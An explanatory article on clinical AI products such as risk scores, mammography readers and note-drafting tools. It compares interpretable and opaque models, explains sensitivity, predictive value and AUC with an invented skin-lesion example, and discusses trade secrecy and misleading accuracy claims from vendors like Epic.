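# Building limits, stated uncertainty and documented failure modes into clinical AI products, and the case against selling them as black boxes

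## Clinical AI products and what makes one a black box

Clinical AI products are programs, built from medical data, that help clinicians care for patients. Some estimate a patient's risk of serious illness, some read scans, some write up consultations and some answer medical questions. Vendors, the companies that develop or sell these products, usually supply them to hospitals or hospital groups. The doctors and nurses who act on the output seldom helped build the products and often cannot see how they arrive at a result. Critics call such opaque products black boxes, and whether medicine should accept them is disputed.

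Clinical AI products are already common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their health record software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI covers statistical and machine-learning models that classify patients or score their risks. Generative AI, which produces text, was less common. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of hospitals had it in their health record software in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

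### Four kinds of product

A risk score runs in the background of the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's notes, test results and orders. One example is the Deterioration Index, made by the record vendor Epic. It estimates how likely a patient on a ward is to need intensive care or an emergency team, or to die, and updates its score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes its use at Stanford Hospital. There the index used 31 measures from the record, and a score of 65 triggered an automatic alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then met and worked through a checklist.

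An image-reading device looks for disease in a scan or photograph. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. It is a neural network, which passes the image through many layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training on earlier images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* groups Transpara's scores into low risk (1 to 7), intermediate risk (8 and 9) and high risk (10). In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

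Note-drafting tools, such as Abridge, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The Digital Medicine Society's overview *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that these tools cut documentation time by 31 to 47% in pilot projects. It also warns that the drafts can carry factual errors into the medical record, so the clinician has more checking to do.

The newest kind is a language model, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers clinical questions. A doctor might ask OpenEvidence which antibiotic suits a patient with poor kidney function and get a written answer with references to the medical literature. Good exam results are a weak guide to how such a model performs in a clinic. DiMe cites models that scored 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making tasks and 40 to 50% on patient safety evaluations. Publication lags well behind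 the technology, so those figures describe older models, and newer ones may do better on all three.

### Who does what

The vendor trains the model and states its intended use, that is, what the product is for, which patients and inputs it is meant for, and who should use it. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to customers either unchanged or adjusted to local data, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

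The hospital decides whether to turn the product on and which settings to use. Epic lets each hospital choose the scores at which the Deterioration Index signals medium and high risk. The University of Minnesota's health system first ran the index with its scores hidden from clinicians. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) compared those scores with what happened to the patients in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Not every hospital checks its models for accuracy. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked at least some of their models, and 71% had checked all or most of them.

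The clinician decides what to do for the patient. As DiMe notes, legal and professional standards still hold the physician responsible for that decision even when software has shaped it. This is true even when the physician has no practical way to evaluate the software's advice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Most AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) route, in which the vendor shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not always require clinical testing, according to the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025). Some software that advises professionals falls outside FDA regulation, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

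In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counts 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list. Of these, 1,230 are in radiology and 1,553 came through the 510(k) route. Mesko adds that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI. If so, the note-drafting and question-answering tools now in clinics are being used without FDA authorisation.

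The other body is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for health record software. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the programme as voluntary. The rule, issued in October 2026, drops the programme's requirement for AI model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). A model card is a short structured document that states a model's purpose, data, performance, limits and known risks.

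### Three meanings of "black box"

People call a product a black box when its model is too complex to follow, when the vendor keeps the model secret, or when the vendor has not published the product's tests and failures. These are separate conditions, but people arguing about clinical AI often switch from one to another.

Complexity is the condition philosophers have examined most closely. A large neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers, none of which individually stands for anything a doctor would recognise. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses two of Anders Søgaard's terms for the resulting opacity, which remains even with full access to the code. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's settings, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output.

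A vendor may also choose to keep a product opaque, withholding the formula, its settings or the training data because competitors could copy them. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* lists trade secrecy, complexity and the lay user's lack of technical knowledge as separate causes of opacity. According to the paper, regulation can reduce secrecy and education can reduce ignorance, but complexity is inherent to machine learning.

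Missing evidence is a separate problem because it concerns the product's record, not its mechanism. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 AI devices to its public list in July 2025, it released summaries but omitted most of the information in the vendors' applications. The AMA guide tells physicians to ask for more detail when a vendor gives no information on known failure modes, the specific ways a product goes wrong.

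Epic, for example, did not report how well its Deterioration Index worked for patients of different races, ages or sexes, so buyers could not learn this from the company. Byrd and colleagues measured it themselves and found that the index caught deterioration among American Indian or Alaska Native patients 0.64 times as often as among White patients. The estimate is rough because it rests on 33 cases of deterioration in the smaller group.

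In the strict sense, a black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because of complexity, secrecy or both. In black-box positioning, a vendor advertises a product's results but withholds how the product works, how the vendor tested it or where it fails.

Real products combine these conditions in different ways. The Deterioration Index is a simple model that its vendor kept secret. It is a form of logistic regression, a method more than half a century old. In its basic version the method multiplies each input x by a fixed weight b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

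p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Anyone with the weights of Epic's deterioration index could check a patient's score on a calculator. But *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic had not made the index's structure, parameters or training procedure public at the time of the study, in which University of Michigan researchers compared the index with their own model, PICTURE. Research papers have since disclosed the type of model and its list of inputs. The study also included NEWS, a warning score from Britain's Royal College of Physicians that does much the same job as the index and has a published formula.

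EchoNet-Measurements is the reverse case, a complex model that its developers opened to inspection. It is a set of neural networks that take 18 measurements from ultrasound scans of the heart. According to *Artificial intelligence automation of echocardiographic measurements*, the developers released it as open source and tested it against sonographers' measurements, using scans left out of training from the hospital that supplied the training data and scans from a second hospital. Nobody can trace by eye how the networks place a measurement, but any hospital can run them on its own scans and measure the errors.

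ScreenPoint's Transpara is complex and commercial, but it has strong public evidence behind it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. However, the trial used version 1.7, and ScreenPoint has since changed the network's architecture in version 2.1, so even good published evidence can describe an older product than the one on sale.

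A vendor needs a separate remedy for each condition. A neural network is still complex after its code is published, and a hospital can use a simple model without knowing how often it is wrong.

### The skin-lesion tool and the measures of error

An imaginary product, with invented numbers, makes the usual measures of error easier to see. The skin-lesion tool takes a photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin, and a neural network turns it into a score for the chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When the score reaches a set threshold, the tool raises an alarm. Suppose that clinicians use it on 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas:

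| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 147 | 165 |
| No alarm | 2 | 833 | 835 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off an alarm, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that do not, here 833 of 980, or 85%. But a clinician looking at an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the positive predictive value, here 18 of 165, or about 11%. The negative predictive value is the share of results without an alarm that are right, here 833 of 835, or 99.8%.

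The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a specialist clinic used the same tool on 1,000 lesions, of which 200 were melanomas, the tool would find 180 of the melanomas and raise 120 false alarms. This means 60% of its alarms would be right, even though the tool itself had not improved.

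The same arithmetic applies to real risk scores. In the Minnesota data, patients deteriorated within 12 hours of only 0.7% of Deterioration Index scores. Byrd and colleagues tried a threshold that caught half of those cases. Its specificity was 84.5%, close to that of the imaginary tool, and 2.1% of its alarms were right. A higher threshold raised that share to 10% but lowered sensitivity to 7.9%.

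AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a model's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A clinician cannot work out from the AUC alone how many alarms will be false.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it is used on. It would affect the skin-lesion tool if the vendor had trained it on photographs of backs and arms and a clinic then used it on scalps. Performance can vary even among neighbouring hospitals. In one of the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the Deterioration Index's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals at Yale New Haven, though the figures do not isolate the cause.

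Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that the suggestion is wrong. For example, a doctor might see that a mole is growing and changing colour but send the patient home because the tool did not flag it.

### The vendor's tasks, in order

The vendor of the skin-lesion tool first chooses between an interpretable model, which a person can follow, and an opaque one. It then decides what to disclose about the model and the data behind it. Next, it looks for failures, such as melanomas under a fingernail that the tool misses. It then measures how uncertain the scores are and builds limits into the product, so that the tool rejects a blurred photograph instead of scoring it. The screen has to show the clinician the doubt that remains in the cases the tool does score. The vendor then publishes the tests, the limits and the known failures.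 After release, it monitors the tool, because patients and cameras change and the vendor updates the model.

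## Choosing between an interpretable model and an opaque one

The vendor's first decision is whether to build an interpretable model or one too complex to follow, such as a large neural network. (Secrecy is a separate problem, which the vendor can end at any time by publishing the model.)

Critics say opaque models hide dangerous errors and are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. Defenders say medicine should judge a model as it judges a drug, by whether it works in careful tests. Much of the dispute is about how much less accurate interpretable models are, and whether testing catches the errors that a person would find by reading the model.

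### What interpretable models look like

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made an influential case against opaque models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds interpretable models, gives no general definition of interpretability because what people can follow differs from field to field. For data in a table, such as ages and blood test results, an interpretable model is often one with few terms, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

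One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors. Medicine has hundreds of similarly short scores, in which a doctor adds up a few points. Doctors worked most of them out by hand, but a computer can also search for the best one by minimising

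share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a richer kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model. It extends the logistic regression behind Epic's Deterioration Index by replacing each fixed weight with a curve:

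log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a graph showing how much one measurement adds or subtracts. The last kind of term covers a pair of measurements and can be shown as a coloured grid.

In their model of death from pneumonia, being under 50 contributes about −0.27 to the log-odds of dying, and being 86 contributes about +0.35. Ignoring the terms for pairs of features, an 86-year-old's odds of dying are therefore e^0.62, or about 1.9, times those of an otherwise identical patient under 50. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which raises a 10% risk to about 23% or more. A doctor can check the graph of each feature's contribution against medical knowledge.

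### How a readable model exposed the asthma error

Caruana and colleagues' paper is best known for describing an error that dates from the mid-1990s. At that time, a large research project was testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, one of which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

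The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The records showed patients' risk with that treatment, not without it. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

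The researchers reasoned that if the rule program had picked up this pattern, the neural networks had too. They could correct it, such as by retraining the networks without the asthma variable, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could see and change the weight on asthma.

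Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 46 measurements for each of 14,199 patients. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients too got earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the 1990s team missed the chest-pain pattern because the rule program produced no rule about it. The graph for heart rate revealed that hospitals had entered every rate between 40 and 120 as zero.

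An expert can easily repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Every graph averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not push the predictions up or down overall.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this error, because a model can score well on old records by using a pattern that makes it dangerous in practice. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate.

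Defenders of opaque models point out that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who should get that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts part of this argument, writing that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. The defenders conclude that a vendor should name the exact decision a model is for and test it on that decision. Such a test could have exposed the asthma error, but only by putting patients at risk, whereas reading the model exposed it beforehand.

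Reading a model also has limits. The asthma rule stood out because any doctor would find it odd, but a plausible false pattern might have gone unnoticed. Large models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, of hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. They did not try to examine every term, and for each of three patients they showed only the six that added most to the patient's risk.

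### Why explaining an opaque model is not the same

Many vendors keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model produces its output. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" at least some of the time. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the vendor could use it in place of the model. So any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it in some cases. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones.

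An explanation can predict the outputs perfectly and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose the skin-lesion tool's network responds to sun damage in the photograph. Sun damage increases with age, so a separate program might reproduce the scores well from the patient's age alone. It would report that the tool had flagged a mole because the patient was 70, although the network never received the patient's age.

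Rudin's argument shows that explanations of opaque models are imperfect, but they can still be useful. The ideal gas law is also inexact, and it still helps people understand gases. But physicists know when the gas law fails and by roughly how much, whereas a doctor looking at an explanation for one patient usually cannot tell whether it is wrong or how far off it is.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, are also limited because they show where the network found something but not what it found. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost the same. Ghassemi and colleagues called this problem the interpretability gap in 2021. A doctor who sees a bright patch over part of a lung has to guess what mattered there, and will probably assume it was whatever the doctor finds suspicious. The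 heatmap then seems to confirm the doctor's opinion, even if the network responded to something else.

Explanations also make people more likely to mistake predictors for causes, according to *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025). For example, a model might predict a higher risk of death for patients on a certain drug because doctors prescribe it to the sickest. A doctor who sees the drug listed as a reason for the prediction might stop prescribing it or dismiss a good model as absurd.

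Rudin concludes from these criticisms that vendors should build models that need no separate explanation, while Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely on thorough testing across varied groups of patients. Neither conclusion supports a vendor offering a heatmap in place of an interpretable model or a proper test.

Explanations are more useful to developers, who can check them against the data. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that responded to the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs. A heatmap highlighting that word would have given developers a good reason to investigate.

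### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. When the data come as a table of meaningful measurements, she writes, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. Caruana and colleagues' results on two hospital datasets support this. The figures are AUCs:

| Model | Interpretable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
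|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and boosted trees each combine too many decision trees for anyone to read. The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on the pneumonia data and tied with boosted trees on readmission, which was tested on 100,823 patients. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model.

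The choice of interpretable model also matters, because a vendor that compared its neural network only with basic logistic regression would find a gap that a better interpretable model might close. Part of the additive model's advantage came from its smooth curves. When Caruana and colleagues made it use the age bands and other ranges that medical experts drew up for the 1990s study, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

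These results date from 2015, and both kinds of method have improved since. The results are a good reason to try an interpretable model first on tabular data, but they do not guarantee that it will perform as well as an opaque one on a new problem.

Interpretability has a clearer drawback in models that read images. Mirai is a neural network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, tried to build a version that people could follow. They first gave Mirai pairs of images in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai rated every pair as low risk, even when the original image contained a suspicious lesion, so it was evidently relying on differences between the left and right breasts.

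The new model, AsymMirai, makes that comparison directly. It keeps Mirai's first stage, a neural network that turns each image into a grid of numerical features. It then subtracts the features of one breast from those of the other, finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two standard views, and averages the two differences to get a risk score. A red box on the mammogram always marks the area the model used, because selecting that area is part of the calculation. But AsymMirai is only partly interpretable, because people can't interpret the features inside the box.

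Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on the same mammograms from Emory University's breast imaging dataset and reported these AUCs:

| Prediction | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cancer within 1 year, African American patients | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Cancer within 1 year, White patients | 0.84 | 0.89 |

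The differences between the two models across all patients were statistically significant, although the paper describes their performance as similar. The one-year gap was widest for African American patients, for whom both models were less accurate. Making the later steps readable did not correct this lower accuracy, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to African American women supplying only 3.75% of the training data for the first stage AsymMirai inherited.

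The red box did make some errors visible. In three women who never developed cancer, AsymMirai gave moderate or high scores because of a breast implant, bad positioning or harmless calcium deposits, and a radiologist could see the cause from the box. Mirai correctly rated the woman with the implant as low risk. It put the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles of risk, and its output gave no sign of an error.

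Donnelly and colleagues also report that AsymMirai's AUC for cancer within three years reached 0.92 in 183 patients for whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. Checking whether the box is stable might help radiologists decide which scores to trust. But only five patients in the wider group of 549 with such stable boxes developed cancer, so the figure needs confirmation in a much larger group.

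*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues mathematically that interpretability can never improve the best attainable accuracy. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. This is correct, but vendors have to find a good model with limited data, some of it wrong, rather than pick the best possible one. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

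### The case for a well-tested black box

The best-known defence of opaque models compares them with medicine's other tools. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) traces it to the philosopher Alex John London, who made it in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood, but doctors use such drugs because they work. Doctors' own judgements can also be hard to explain, so demanding explanations only from software would be a double standard. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests.

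Critics answer that the evidence for an AI model is more likely to mislead than the evidence for a drug. A randomised trial compares similar patients who did and did not receive the drug. But developers usually test a model on old records, in which past treatment has changed the outcomes, as it did for the asthma patients. A tablet is also the same in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change with a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

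A vendor that defends a black box by comparing it to aspirin should also have evidence as good as the evidence for aspirin. Many vendors do not, since the FDA can clear an AI device through its 510(k) route without clinical testing.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out what that evidence might include. They argue that a doctor can trust a result when it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They list four grounds for considering such a program reliable:

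- Its developers have checked it against known solutions and experimental data.
- They have tested whether its results reflect real features of the problem or are side effects of how they built the model.
- It has a record of past successes and failures.
- Experts have assessed it.

Reliability can also differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital therefore cannot rely only on another hospital's tests.

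Durán and Jongsma also object to the usual remedies for opacity. If a second program explains the first, someone has to show that the second program is right, and it may be just as hard to understand. This is a strong objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to Caruana and colleagues' additive model, which doesn't need a second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but for risk scores, the results on tabular data are evidence against this.

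Even a trustworthy result does not tell a doctor what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable program warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another, equally concerned for the baby's safety, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction cannot settle which choice is better, and an interpretable model could not either.

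*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* calls for two kinds of study before anyone trusts an opaque model. Validation studies check its predictions on patients outside the training data. Impact studies measure whether using it improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together. Validation on old records could miss an error like the asthma rule, but an impact study could catch it if the study were large enough and followed the affected patients.

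Other defenders judge each use by its circumstances. Prince and Savulescu (2026), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, oppose automatic bans. They would allow an opaque model if it is highly accurate and reliable and other conditions are met, such as patient consent and regulatory oversight. They also weigh urgency, seriousness, bias and people's role in the decision. An emergency might justify a model that would be unacceptable when doctors have weeks to decide. But they do not say how accurate a model must be, so a vendor and a hospital could both accept their framework and still disagree about the same product.

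*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Even a very accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but experiments are needed to find out whether they would.

Freyer and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable. Seventeen favoured a general requirement and 27 opposed one. Only three papers explicitly called for models that are explainable by design, which is Rudin's position. The others in favour would also accept post hoc explanations, or did not insist on either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* covers 34 publications and reports no consensus and no trend over time. These counts show that ethicists are divided, but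 they don't measure which models are safer.

### When no interpretable model can do the job

For some products, the vendor has no real choice. No interpretable model can turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note or answer a doctor's written question about antibiotics. In much of medical imaging, the available interpretable alternatives still depend on a neural network to process the pixels, as AsymMirai does.

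In these cases it matters whether a clinician can check the output without understanding how the model produced it. A sonographer can see whether EchoNet-Measurements has put a line in the wrong place on a heart scan. A doctor who was present at a consultation can compare the draft note with what the patient said, although a missing sentence is easy to overlook. When a language model cites a medical guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the answer, even though the citation does not explain how the model produced that answer.

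A prediction of cancer within five years is much harder to check. The radiologist cannot see the outcome in the mammogram, and by the time anyone knows whether the score was right, the decision is years old. An opaque model that makes this kind of prediction needs much stronger evidence.

Vendors can sometimes limit the opaque part to steps that people can check. The skin-lesion tool could use a neural network to outline the mole and measure its width, asymmetry and range of colours. A short point score could then turn those measurements into a risk estimate. The doctor could correct a bad outline and recalculate the score. This design might miss patterns that a network would find in the whole photograph, so the vendor would have to compare the performance of the two approaches.

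### A rule for choosing

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* argues that the need for explanation depends on the tool and how people use it. A vendor can still follow the same procedure each time.

For tabular data, the vendor should start with the published score that doctors already use, then build a short point score and an additive model. For images, it should try a network that produces checkable measurements, followed by a simple score. It should give the interpretable models as much time and as good data as the opaque one, and have clinicians read them and correct any errors before the comparison. If an interpretable model performs as well, the vendor should sell that one. Rudin suggests making this a legal requirement for certain high-stakes decisions. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate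 the interpretable methods were.

If the opaque model does better, the vendor needs to know whether the gain is worth having. A difference in AUC cannot settle this, because AUC does not show how many patients would benefit. Before the vendor compares the models, clinicians should decide how many more patients would have to benefit to justify a model they cannot follow. The vendor should then test both models on the same patients, at thresholds that produce equal numbers of false alarms.

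Suppose that the clinicians ask for at least 5 more melanomas found per 10,000 lesions. In an invented test on 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas, the skin-lesion tool's network finds 180 and the point score finds 170. Both find 164 of the same melanomas, the network alone finds 16 and the point score alone finds 6. If b and c are the numbers that only one model finds and n is the number of melanomas, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

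(b − c) ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

This gives 10 ± 9, or between 1 and 19 more melanomas per 10,000 lesions. The true gain could be well below 5, so the test does not yet justify choosing the network. If a test four times as large found the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 5.5 to 14.5, and the network would pass.

When past treatment may have distorted the records, an opaque model can pass even though its gain comes from an error like the asthma rule. An opaque model that helps decide who gets treatment therefore also needs a prospective study, which follows patients while clinicians use the model and compares their outcomes with those under usual care. The vendor should first run the model with its scores hidden from clinicians, and should set rules for stopping the study early if patients come to harm.

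Before selling an opaque model, the vendor should be able to show a hospital:

- the results of the best interpretable model on the same patients
- tests at hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate results for each major patient group
- tests of how the output changes with different equipment, missing data and poor images
- a study of its effect on patients' care, if it influences treatment or if clinicians cannot check its output
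- a plan for repeating the tests after each update

If the vendor has no impact study yet, it can offer the model to hospitals for research, with the scores kept out of patients' care until the study begins.

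## Trade secrecy and accuracy claims in three products

Many vendors keep their model's formula and training data secret and advertise one or two impressive figures. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but not for all of it.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that clinical models cost far more to build than to copy. A vendor may pay specialists to label thousands of images, and a rival with the finished model could sell it without that expense. Simple models are the easiest to copy, since the weights of a logistic regression can fit on one page.

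Patents give only partial protection. Silcox, Rai and Sharma explain in *Trust, but Verify* that US Supreme Court decisions have made medical diagnostics and software harder to patent, and that neither patents nor copyright covers raw data. Every venture capitalist they interviewed saw secrecy about training data and model details as a key way to protect investment.

The risk of copying is a good reason to withhold the weights and training data, but a poor reason to withhold test results, because nobody can rebuild a model from its sensitivity. In interviews with Silcox and colleagues, the people who choose software for hospitals were most interested in performance, including sensitivity and specificity. Competitors' salespeople can quote a list of known failures, but clinicians need that list to use the product safely.

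Privacy law also limits what a vendor can release, because training data come from patients' records. The vendor can still report the patients' ages, regions and other illnesses, and say what it trained the model to predict. Silcox and colleagues describe an algorithm that was meant to find seriously ill patients but had learned to predict the cost of their care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. This cut the number of Black patients it picked out for extra help by more than half. A one-line description of the training target would have given buyers a reason to check for this.

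Staff can game a score even when its formula is secret, because they can learn which entries raise it by watching it change. A nurse who wants a patient moved to intensive care, for example, could record a slightly faster breathing rate. Britain's NEWS warning score has a published formula despite this risk. Gaming is a bigger danger when a score affects what a hospital is paid. In that case the vendor could show the formula to an independent auditor and keep it from the people being scored.

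Security is a stronger reason for keeping a neural network's weights private. An attacker who has them can more easily find changes to an image that make the network misread it. Publishing the network's error rates helps an attacker much less.

Some vendors compromise by disclosing details to customers in confidence. Epic, for example, gives its customers a model brief for each of its predictive models. Lu, Callahan and Patel (2022), in *Assessment of adherence to reporting guidelines by commonly used clinical prediction models*, checked 12 briefs against published reporting guidelines. All 12 gave an AUC, but only eight gave the positive predictive value, five the sensitivity and one the specificity. None included a calibration plot, which shows whether the predicted risks match how often the event happens. The paper also omits details of the models to avoid breaking Epic's copyright policy.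 Confidential disclosure therefore left customers without basic figures and made public criticism harder.

### How a 95% accurate tool can miss half the melanomas

A vendor can also mislead buyers with a figure that is true. Suppose that the vendor of the skin-lesion tool advertises it as "95% accurate" after an invented test on 1,000 lesions:

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
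| Alarm | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No alarm | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 10 melanomas and 940 harmless lesions, or 950 of the 1,000, so the claim is correct. But it misses half the melanomas. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the disease is:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Here the prevalence is 2%, so sensitivity has a weight of only 2% in the accuracy figure. A tool that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. The version of the tool described earlier, which found 18 of the 20 melanomas and raised 147 false alarms, is only 85% accurate.

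The vendor could also truthfully claim that 99% of the lesions the tool clears are harmless (940 of 950), but 98% of all the lesions were harmless to begin with. To judge the tool, a buyer needs all four counts in the table and a description of the patients they came from.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis plays a part in about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is often hard to recognise at first. Epic's Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic built the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

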